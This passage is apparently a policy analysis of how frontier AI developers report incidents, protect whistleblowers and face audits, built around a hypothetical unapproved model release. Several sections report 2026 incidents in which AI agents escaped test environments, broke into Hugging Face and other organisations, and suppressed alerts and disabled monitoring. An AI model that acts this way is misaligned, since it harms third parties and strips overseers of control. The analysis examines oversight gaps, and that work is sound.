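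EU rules cover a broader range of incidents. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the voluntary code of practice have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They then send updates and a final report.

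| | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by type of incident |
| Recipient | OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Serious cyberattack by a model, nobody injured | Usually not covered | Usually not covered | Covered |
| Release without the committee's approval, nobody harmed | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

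New York's shorter deadline means it will hear about a fatal accident 12 days sooner than California, but neither state will hear about Corvane's pilot, because their rules don't cover it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best test of these rules so far is a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents escaped their test environments or reached outside systems without permission. These were containment failures. No executive released the models while claiming to have approval, and the incidents do not show that anyone bypassed a veto. But they do show how quickly developers notice and disclose an embarrassing event.

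In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack with their usual safeguards switched off. Agents running on those models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, including roughly two and a half days of activity inside its systems. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets.

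Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone had publicly connected it to OpenAI. The Associated Press dates OpenAI's announcement to 21 July, 12 days after the first recorded action. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

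The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho. The attack did not fit the first three kinds of incident because, although OpenAI had clearly lost control of its models, nobody died or suffered a bodily injury, and the damage was far from catastrophic.

The fourth kind is less clear. KQED writes that the law expressly excludes the type of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. A better argument for the state's view may be that breaking out of a test environment is not necessarily deception, even if the developer doesn't notice.

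A later incident fits the fourth kind better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring during ordinary internal use. Whether OpenAI had to tell the state depends on whether the agents used deception and whether their behaviour demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. If it did file a report, the public has no right to see it.

OpenAI's voluntary announcement came sooner than SB 53 would have required. Even if OpenAI had discovered the attack on the day it ended, 13 July, a 15-day deadline would have given it until 28 July. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. But Hugging Face had already published its own account by then, so staying silent would have carried a considerable risk of exposure.

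The EU's rule for serious cybersecurity breaches, which sets a five-day reporting deadline, seems most likely to cover the attack. It is less certain how the rule treats an experimental model that the developer has not put on the European market. At least one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was not such a model.

Hugging Face could detect the attack because it was the victim and the evidence was on its own servers. An evaded veto often has no victim who holds such evidence, and the telephone company's subscribers would have had none.

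### Slower disclosures

Reuters reports that developers including OpenAI often disclosed other incidents weeks or months after they occurred, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The earliest of those evaluations took place at least three months before the announcement. Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, which suggests that the attack on Hugging Face prompted other developers to check their records or to publish what they had already found.

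California also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If they did, a prompt report might have led an agency to ask OpenAI about its test environments several weeks before the larger attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 would not have required that report, since unauthorised access to data is not a bodily injury.

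OpenAI was much faster in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run escaped its test environment and reached an outside chatbot. According to the state's account, summarised by IBTimes UK, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. OpenAI had published a report on the incident by 25 September, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). So a developer can investigate and disclose an incident within a week when it monitors closely and expects outsiders to be interested.

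The public knows only about incidents that someone disclosed. KQED noted in July that several other developers, including Google DeepMind and xAI, had not reported any containment failures but may still have had some. A company with weak monitoring could have a clean public record because it missed its own incidents.

### California's lawsuit

State officials tried to learn more using their general investigative powers. On 4 August, in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), several states asked OpenAI for all its material on how it discovered the attack, the unreleased model involved, and any internal review. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, around the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General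 Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into incidents involving OpenAI's models.

On 16 November California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The state relies on two laws much older than SB 53. It claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, partly by assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. The California Department of Justice alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. The state also claims that the unsafe testing was a public nuisance, meaning that it interfered with the rights of a considerable number of people.

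California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named companies, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted misleading statements by the number of people they reached. An order to change its practices would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

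California alleges that by the time of its lawsuit, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators there were more than 80, according to IBTimes UK. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had publicly reported no more than a third of the incidents. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the higher figure exceeds the number outside researchers had found on their own.

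The gap does not prove that OpenAI concealed more than 50 serious incidents. The figure of 80 counts losses of control during testing, not successful attacks, and some may have been minor or ended before an agent reached anyone else's systems. OpenAI may also have been investigating some of them before publishing. To judge the gap, outsiders would need a list of each incident's date, severity and outcome, and the state says it does not have one either.

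The dispute over the subpoena centres on that complaint. California alleges that OpenAI refused to detail all the incidents it knew about and answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, describes this as an accusation of repeated obstruction. The lawsuit came less than two months after the subpoena, and companies and investigators commonly negotiate for longer than that over what a subpoena covers.

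OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem that all the major developers had found. He said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that he also listed steps OpenAI had taken since July, including publishing a detailed technical report, commissioning an independent one, notifying the affected organisations and strengthening its safeguards. This is a fair answer to the charge that OpenAI has said little about the attack on Hugging Face, but it does not explain the difference between 27 and 80.

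Whatever the court decides, a subpoena is a slower way to learn about an incident than a reporting duty. Investigators also need a reason to issue one, which they had here because Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked. They would have had no reason to subpoena Corvane about a pilot that looked like any other customer-service chat.

### What OpenAI has promised and proposed

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents of this kind. According to Reuters, the company said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* describes six reports that OpenAI has also disclosed about its models' behaviour.

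The promise covers much more than SB 53 because it applies even if nobody is injured. But it is voluntary, and OpenAI decides what counts as an incident and when it has learned enough to publish. The alleged gap remained two months later. The framework is about the behaviour of AI agents, so it has no obvious place to report that a person released a model without approval.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that on 21 August OpenAI called for SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential data.

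The word "could" is an improvement because it would make some near misses reportable before anybody was hurt. The rest of the definition is narrow. It would cover the attack on Hugging Face and the alleged access to Australian government data. It would not cover an agent that took over OpenAI's own infrastructure, because OpenAI is not a third party. It would also exclude an agent that escaped and posted something harmless on a public website, and a release that the committee never approved.

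OpenAI made its request ten days before California's legislative session ended on 31 August, which left very little time for amendments. No change to the reporting duty appears to have passed. Under SB 53, OES can accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict, so a broader federal rule could take effect in California without a new state law. No such federal rule exists yet.

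### Would a duty to report near misses work?

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Reporting near misses helps prevent disasters because near misses are more common and often have the same causes. US aviation has relied on such reports for decades. Pilots can report an unintentional mistake to NASA in confidence, and if they do so within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives any penalty.

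The workload seems manageable for the agency, although the usual objection is that it would receive too many reports to handle. Suppose ten large developers each had 80 losses of control a year, the figure California attributes to OpenAI over an unstated period. OES would receive 800 reports a year. If each took an analyst two working days, the work would take 1,600 days, or about seven full-time staff. That is a lot for an office that mainly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes, but hiring them would be possible.

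The number of reports could grow quickly because developers are running more agents every year and better monitoring finds more incidents. A definition that included every blocked attempt to open a forbidden web page might produce thousands of reports a day. It would help to have two tiers, with developers reporting within days any incident in which a model reached a system outside the company or disabled its monitoring, and sending a list of the rest every three months.

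A duty to report near misses could also discourage companies from looking for them. A developer that monitors its agents carefully will find more to report than one that doesn't, and will look worse in any public total. After the July attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR. A reporting rule therefore needs to be paired with a minimum standard of monitoring, as OpenAI recognises in its proposal.

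Even a good near-miss rule would catch few evaded vetoes. For example, Tern worked as intended in the telephone company's chat, and only the committee's decision was missing.

### Would a duty to report missing approvals work?

The most direct rule would require a developer to report when someone has released or used a frontier model without an approval that the company's policies required. The developer would have to tell OES and its own safety committee within 15 days of discovering it.

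This would not flood the agency with reports. Corvane's access log showed three exceptions in one quarter, or 12 a year at that rate, so ten similar developers would send about 120 reports a year. Some would be as minor as the case of the university laboratory whose approval had expired. The rule could let developers list such cases once a quarter if only a few people had access and all the safeguards were on.

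Getting anyone to file is harder. Somebody must first discover the missing approval, which in most companies would require an access log and a routine check against the approval records. With the nightly check, Corvane would discover the telephone company's pilot on 21 March and have to report it by 5 April. Otherwise, only the sales director would know about the pilot, and would have good reason to keep quiet.

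A chief executive who ordered the release might also control the company's reports to the state, but the reporting duty would still make concealment riskier. At present, an executive who hides a missing approval may break only an internal policy. Under this rule, the company would break the law by hiding it, and the executive would need the general counsel and compliance staff to cooperate. Committee members would also get a copy of the report, and because they know what they approved, they could tell OES if it was false or incomplete.

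If companies had to report releases that lacked a required approval, they could respond by requiring fewer approvals. A developer without a safety committee would never have a missing approval to report, so the rule would burden the companies that had set one up. Legislators could reduce this incentive by requiring every large developer to name someone who must approve each release, even if that person is the chief executive.

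They could also adopt aviation's waiver, which would reduce penalties for a company that promptly reports an honest mistake. Corvane could then admit that its laboratory approval had expired and face only a small penalty. The waiver should not cover deliberate false claims of approval, and hiding a missing approval would have to carry a clearly higher penalty than reporting one. Otherwise, a company that had just discovered the telephone company's pilot project might reasonably decide to end it and tell no one.

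## Can employees get a warning to the people who hold the veto?

A company that leaves an unapproved release out of its register and reports can't easily hide it from the engineers who switched the model on. In all three documented cases, somebody inside OpenAI noticed first, and in the India case an employee happened to mention the test to Tasha McCauley after a board meeting. California's SB 53 makes such warnings less dependent on luck. It protects some employees who report problems, and it requires the largest developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and pass what it receives to their directors. But a report may take more than three months to reach the directors, and an engineer who writes directly to the safety committee may have weaker legal protection than one who calls the attorney general.

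### From the engineer to the committee

Suppose that on 21 March a Corvane engineer sees Tern answering the telephone company's subscribers with the biological-weapons filter off. She has heard that the committee approved only a small test. If she follows the usual chain of command, her warning has to go through several people, and management can stop or delay it at each step.

| Stage | How management can stop or delay the warning |
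| --- | --- |
| She checks whether the committee approved the pilot | Keep the committee's decisions confidential, or assure her that the 2 March approval covers it |
| She tells her manager | Tell her to drop it, or refer her to the sales director |
| The manager tells the legal or compliance staff | Treat it as a commercial matter, or leave the inquiry open for months |
| They tell the chief executive | Settle it privately, without telling the board |
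| The chief executive tells the committee | Send a summary that leaves out the filter |

The warning can fail even if most of these people never lie, because each may believe that somebody else is dealing with it.

Something similar reportedly happened at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which 20 House Democrats, citing The New York Times, say that two employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. According to the letter, the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account is third-hand, but if it is right, the warning reached people who could act on it and went no further. It is not publicly known whether anybody told the Safety and Security Committee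 (SSC).

An engineer could avoid all this by writing to a committee member directly. That is harder with the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), because OpenAI and Microsoft have never publicly named its members.

### Which reports SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 gives specific protection to a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear how many employees that covers, and the courts may have to decide. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a broad reading would include anyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading would include only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks.

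A frontier developer may not retaliate against covered employees for reporting, or use a contract to stop them from reporting, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The same protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53's rules on frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and honest statements.

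A bypassed veto can therefore qualify even if it endangers nobody, as long as it also breaks one of those rules. Corvane's engineer could report that the company gave a new frontier model to a customer without publishing a transparency report. She could also report that it broke its framework, if the framework promised that the committee would approve such releases. The missing report is the safer complaint because anyone can check the company's website for it. She doesn't have to be right about either violation, as long as her belief is reasonable.

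Her position would be much weaker if Corvane had already published a report on Tern and if Corvane's framework, like OpenAI's, said only that the committee "can review" decisions.

She would then have to rely on the danger itself, which must be catastrophic. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, whereas New York's existing whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. A missing biological-weapons filter might meet the standard, but an engineer who doesn't work on biological risks would struggle to judge whether it does.

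### Who is left out

An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. The institute argues that it protects all of a developer's employees when they report violations of SB 53, whether or not their jobs involve safety. This is probably right, because the legislature wrote into SB 53 that the new protections do not limit the rights of "employees who are not covered employees" to report violations of the act.

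Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, reads the same clause less favourably, as near to an admission that many potential whistleblowers are not covered. Her criticism is fair for reports of danger but less so for reports of violations, as the likely position of different people shows:

| Who reports | A violation of SB 53 | A catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
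| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety researcher who assesses biological risks | Protected | Protected |
| Engineer who connects customers to models | Protected by the general law | Probably not protected |
| Contractor who tests the filter | Not protected, unless a court treats the contractor as an employee | Not protected, with the same exception |
| Outside evaluation company | Not protected | Not protected |

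An earlier version of SB 53 protected contractors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists their removal among the changes legislators made to answer opponents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing who is eligible for protection.

Leaving contractors out matters for vetoes because frontier developers often use them to attack and evaluate models before release. A contractor whose job is to test Tern's filter is likely to notice that someone has switched it off. Corvane could end the contract the next day, and the contractor would have no claim under SB 53.

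### Is the committee on the list of recipients?

Under SB 53, covered employees are protected if they report to federal officials or California's attorney general. Inside the company, they can go to anyone who has authority over them, or to a fellow covered employee with the power to look into the problem or fix it. The general law has a similar list that includes any government agency. Neither list mentions a board or a safety committee.

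An outside director on a safety committee is not normally an employee, so an engineer's report to one would have to count as a report to "a person with authority over" the engineer. A court might well accept that, since directors ultimately control the company. The argument is weaker for the SSC, which is a committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, and weaker still for a Microsoft employee on the DSB, who has no authority over OpenAI's engineers.

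Legislators could fix this by adding one line that protects reports to members of any body that approves releases. Until then, the engineer could send the same message to her manager, which the law clearly protects, and copy the committee. If Corvane punished her and cited only the copy, a court would probably suspect that the real reason was her report to her manager.

### The anonymous channel

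Every large frontier developer must also provide "a reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company poses a catastrophic danger or has violated SB 53. The developer must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.

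This creates a legal route to the board that doesn't depend on management's goodwill. The company must share the reports themselves, so a bland summary from the legal department does not seem to be enough. But the route is slow. If Corvane's directors received their first-quarter papers on 20 March and the engineer reported the pilot on the 21st, the company could lawfully wait until 30 June, 101 days later. By then she would have received three monthly updates about the problem, and the committee might still not know about it.

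The act only weakly excludes accused officers and directors from seeing reports about them. If a report alleges wrongdoing by one of them, the duty to share it "shall not apply" to that person. On a literal reading, Corvane doesn't have to show its chief executive a report that accuses them, but nothing in this clause forbids it. The person who runs the channel may also answer to the accused. The institute worries about channels owned by in-house lawyers, who owe their duty to the company, or by an executive who might be the subject of a report.

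The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's SSC, would sit on the nonprofit's board after the restructuring but only observe meetings of the for-profit company's board. If the for-profit company is the "developer", SB 53 does not guarantee him the reports, because he is not one of that company's directors. He may still see them as an observer.

The institute notes that companies can probably work out who sent an anonymous report, especially if few people can use the channel, and that the act doesn't explicitly stop them from trying. Corvane might have only four engineers who knew about the filter. An employee who reports in good faith but without "reasonable cause" has used the channel properly, yet she may have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and fires her.

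Only large frontier developers must have the channel. In January 2026 the institute could publicly identify just one, OpenAI, partly because companies rarely publish how much computing power they use. There are probably more now.

### What happens if the company retaliates

If Corvane fires the engineer and she sues, she must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the firing. Corvane must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. She can also ask for an injunction, a court order that could stop the retaliation while the case continues. In deciding whether to grant it, the judge must consider whether her treatment would frighten other employees into silence. An appeal doesn't suspend the injunction. If she wins the case, the court can make Corvane pay her lawyers' fees.

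Luskin objects that the act, unlike most whistleblower laws, doesn't specify back pay or damages, and that it lets employers insist on private arbitration. The institute is more optimistic because it thinks an employee who won a lawsuit would be entitled to damages. It agrees that the state's penalty of up to $10,000 per violation is too small. That is 1% of the maximum penalty for breaking SB 53's other rules and 0.5% of what the telephone contract was worth to Corvane.

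### A regulator or the public instead

A committee can withdraw a model within a day but may be the hardest body for employees to reach. The attorney general is easier to reach, and the law clearly protects reports to his office. He can also demand documents, as he has from OpenAI. But he has no deadline to act and no duty to tell the committee, so if an engineer reports only to him, the model may keep running for months. If the report describes a danger but no violation, the institute doubts that he has a clear mandate to act.

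The institute also writes that these outside channels have no confidentiality requirement, which seems slightly too pessimistic. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the attorney general's whistleblower hotline must keep a caller's identity secret, but only during the initial review. Reports from covered employees are also exempt from public records requests. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must send the legislature and the governor a yearly anonymised summary of the reports.

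The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* cites preliminary results from the group's own survey, in which very few employees of frontier companies trusted government officials to handle complex reports quickly and knowledgeably. The survey is weak evidence of how widespread this view is, because the group campaigns for stronger protections, gives no figures and relied on volunteer respondents.

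SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect employees who go to the press, even if the danger is imminent. Going public can still work. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it, but the confirmation didn't establish whether the DSB had approved the test. An engineer who publishes internal documents to prove such a claim risks a lawsuit for breach of confidentiality.

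Outside safety groups are in between, and the law protects reports to them no better. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. The three alleged that the company was punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that OpenAI had allowed to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR.

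OpenAI says the three repeatedly broke its rules on handling sensitive information and that it doesn't fire people for raising concerns. Constantin reports that the company had checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a Redwood researcher. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Wang says the company's reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she once needed that access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

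No independent party has established which side is right. Even if the researchers' account is right, SB 53 might not help them much, because METR and Redwood are not on its list of recipients. The researchers would probably need to show that they had also reported a violation or a catastrophic danger to a manager or an official, and that this report contributed to their firings. An employer can also defend itself by citing an independent reason for a firing, such as a breach of confidentiality rules.

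Whoever is right, an engineer who has followed the dispute may decide that even the protected channels are too risky. Wang wrote that the message to OpenAI's staff was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". The House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Such a promise would cover more than SB 53 does.

### Europe has broader rules

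The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, protects many of the people California leaves out. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, these include suppliers, shareholders, board members, unpaid advisers and outside evaluators. Companies with more than 50 employees must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within 7 days and give feedback within 3 months. An employer accused of retaliation must prove that its action had another cause, and the employee doesn't first have to prove that the report led to it. The directive also protects people who go public in some cases, such as when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

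California is stricter on feedback because it requires monthly updates, while the EU directive allows three months for a reply. California also guarantees that reports reach the directors, whereas the directive lets companies choose an impartial person or department to follow up on them.

Since August 2026 the directive has applied to breaches of the EU AI Act. In November 2025 the AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened an online channel where people who work with these developers can report suspected breaches anonymously. Its officials could compare a report with the model documentation the company had filed, which a journalist could not do.

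But the whistleblower still has to report a breach of EU law. Bypassing a safety committee is not a breach in itself, although a company that did so might also have neglected its duty to assess and reduce serious risks. An engineer employed in San Francisco would probably get little protection from the directive, because member states enforce it through their own laws. She could still send the AI Office an anonymous report.

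### The federal bill would protect more people

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with three Democratic and two other Republican senators. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to a regulator, law enforcement, any member of Congress, a supervisor, or anyone working for the employer whom they reasonably believe can act on the problem. Committee members who hold the veto could fit this last group more easily than they fit California's list.

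Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to a federal court if the department took more than 180 days to decide. A successful claimant would get their job back, damages and double back pay. No employment contract could waive these rights or force the claimant into arbitration first.

Yet the federal bill covers fewer kinds of report than SB 53 when nobody is in danger. It protects reports of violations of federal law, of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and of failures to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger". A company that breaks its published framework violates California law, so the bill might not protect an employee who reports this if the bypassed veto created no danger. Where there is a danger, the bill would help more people than SB 53 because it sets no minimum number of deaths.

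The bill has not become law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* records that 22 groups wrote in support of the bill to the chairman of the Senate health and labour committee, which has jurisdiction over it. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

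*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. That doesn't obviously hurt a bipartisan bill, but new committee leaders will have their own priorities.

Congress could also weaken the Californian protections unintentionally. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* reports that the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, combined whistleblower protections with a three-year block on state laws governing AI development. The draft has since been split into several bills, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that one sponsor's office expects federal rules to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If federal law displaced SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, employees reporting a bypassed committee could no longer rely on a breach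 of that duty and would need an equivalent federal one.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign, and that the company backed down after press coverage. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published the open letter on the right to warn. They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

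Later in 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns that offers an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company tells employees to use the same policy to report breaches of the framework, and promises to investigate them. This improves on the exit agreements, but OpenAI doesn't promise that a report about a bypassed committee will reach that committee.

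Disputes have continued under the new policy. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, an accusation she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody outside the company can tell whether such a firing is retaliation. A judge could demand the evidence, but only if the employee has a legally recognised claim.

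Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff could anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company had to protect them from retaliation. That officer also decided on releases together with the chief executive, so a complaint could have gone to the person it was about. To address this, Anthropic provided a way to send reports about the officer's conduct to one or more directors. The officer also had to update the board regularly on substantial breaches. Anthropic promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns.

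When Anthropic published that version, it admitted several breaches of the previous one. For example, it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests might have drawn out slightly better performance if staff had used standard techniques. The company judged the risk minimal in each case. Reporting a three-day delay shows that Anthropic was at least checking its own compliance, but these failures are easy to admit, so they don't show whether it would have been as open about a release that an executive had pushed through without the required decision.

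### How often do insiders expose wrongdoing?

Nobody has measured this for AI companies, but economists have studied it for corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They found the cases mainly through shareholder lawsuits and traced who first exposed each one. They attributed 17% of detections to employees, compared with 10% to auditors and 7% to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that polices financial markets.

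Employees' tips uncovered about 22% of the cases in the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 report, which is close to the economists' 17% even though the two studies covered very different frauds. The report draws on a survey in which examiners described 1,921 cases they had investigated around the world. Tips from all sources uncovered 43% of the cases, about three times as many as internal audit, and external auditors uncovered only 3%. Employees provided 52% of the tips, which gives the 22% figure (0.43 × 0.52), and the rest came from customers, suppliers and other people.

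Like the list of known evasions, these figures cover only what somebody discovered, so they can't be used to work out how often an employee who sees a fraud reports it. In a later study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated how many frauds go undetected by looking at the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002. Its clients all had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look hard for old frauds. The economists compared those clients with other companies and estimated that only about a third of frauds normally come to light. Employees could therefore account for a large share of detected frauds while most frauds stay hidden.

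The original study also suggests why employees stay silent. Of the employees the economists could identify as having reported a fraud, 82% lost their job, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Financial rewards seemed to encourage reporting. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the False Claims Act often lets whistleblowers share what the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries. The industries differ in other ways too, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill offers a reward, and an AI researcher with millions of dollars in equity has a lot to lose by reporting.

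Veto evasion is probably harder for employees to recognise than fraud. A bookkeeper who sees a payment to an invented supplier knows that something is wrong, but an engineer who connects Tern to a telephone company sees an ordinary product launch unless she knows what the committee approved.

Small, secretive teams also have fewer potential whistleblowers. If each person who knows about an evasion has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one will is over 99% with 100 people but only 23% with five. A whistleblower is also easier to identify among five people, which should lower each person's chance of reporting. But many AI researchers care about safety more than a typical employee cares about accounting rules. KJZZ reports that more than a thousand staff at top AI companies signed an open letter in July calling for slower development, though signing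 a letter with that many colleagues is much safer than reporting an evasion that only five people know about.

Developers can cheaply make warnings more likely to reach the committee by letting staff look up what it has approved. Corvane's engineer would then have seen the limit of 50 testers on the day she connected the telephone company. If the committee had also had its own address for reports, with each message copied to an outside lawyer, she could have told its members that afternoon.

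## What can an auditor find that a company's own reports leave out?

A company's safety and incident reports contain only what the company chose or had to include, but an auditor can open the records behind them. An auditor can also ask who approved each release, even if nothing about it looks suspicious. An engineer can report an unapproved release only if she notices it, and she risks her job by reporting it, while an auditor risks much less by asking.

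Experience with financial audits suggests modest expectations. In the fraud examiners' 2024 report, external auditors uncovered far fewer frauds than employees' tips did. One likely reason is that auditors in an ordinary financial audit mainly check the accounts and look for deception only incidentally. An auditor is similarly unlikely to discover that a company bypassed its safety committee unless instructed to check for that.

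### Testing a model and checking a decision

Most outside scrutiny of AI models consists of evaluations, which measure what a model does, such as whether it helps people hack into computers. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the company made the decisions that the law or its own rules required. Suppose an outside laboratory had tested Tern in February, with the biological-weapons filter on, and found it safe. Even if accurate, that result would not show whether Corvane's committee had approved the telephone company's chat.

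*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) defines a compliance review as an independent outside assessment of whether a company follows its safety framework. It distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough to control the risks. A company whose framework lets the chief executive decide everything could easily pass a compliance review. Anthropic and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, had already committed to commissioning compliance reviews when the paper appeared.

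People also use the word "audit" loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on auditing integrated AI systems, found that most of the audits had no independent outside auditor and that over half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role. It concluded that these audits were more like evaluations than formal audits. When a company says a model has been audited, the auditor may not have seen any of the company's decisions.

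A good evaluation can help someone evade a veto if colleagues mistake it for permission. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that a finding should apply only to the version, uses, users and controls that the evaluator examined. Under that rule, Corvane's sales director could not use the February test to reassure the engineers about 300,000 subscribers and a missing filter.

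### What the auditor has to see

To find the telephone company's pilot, an auditor would want five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What the auditor would learn at Corvane |
| --- | --- |
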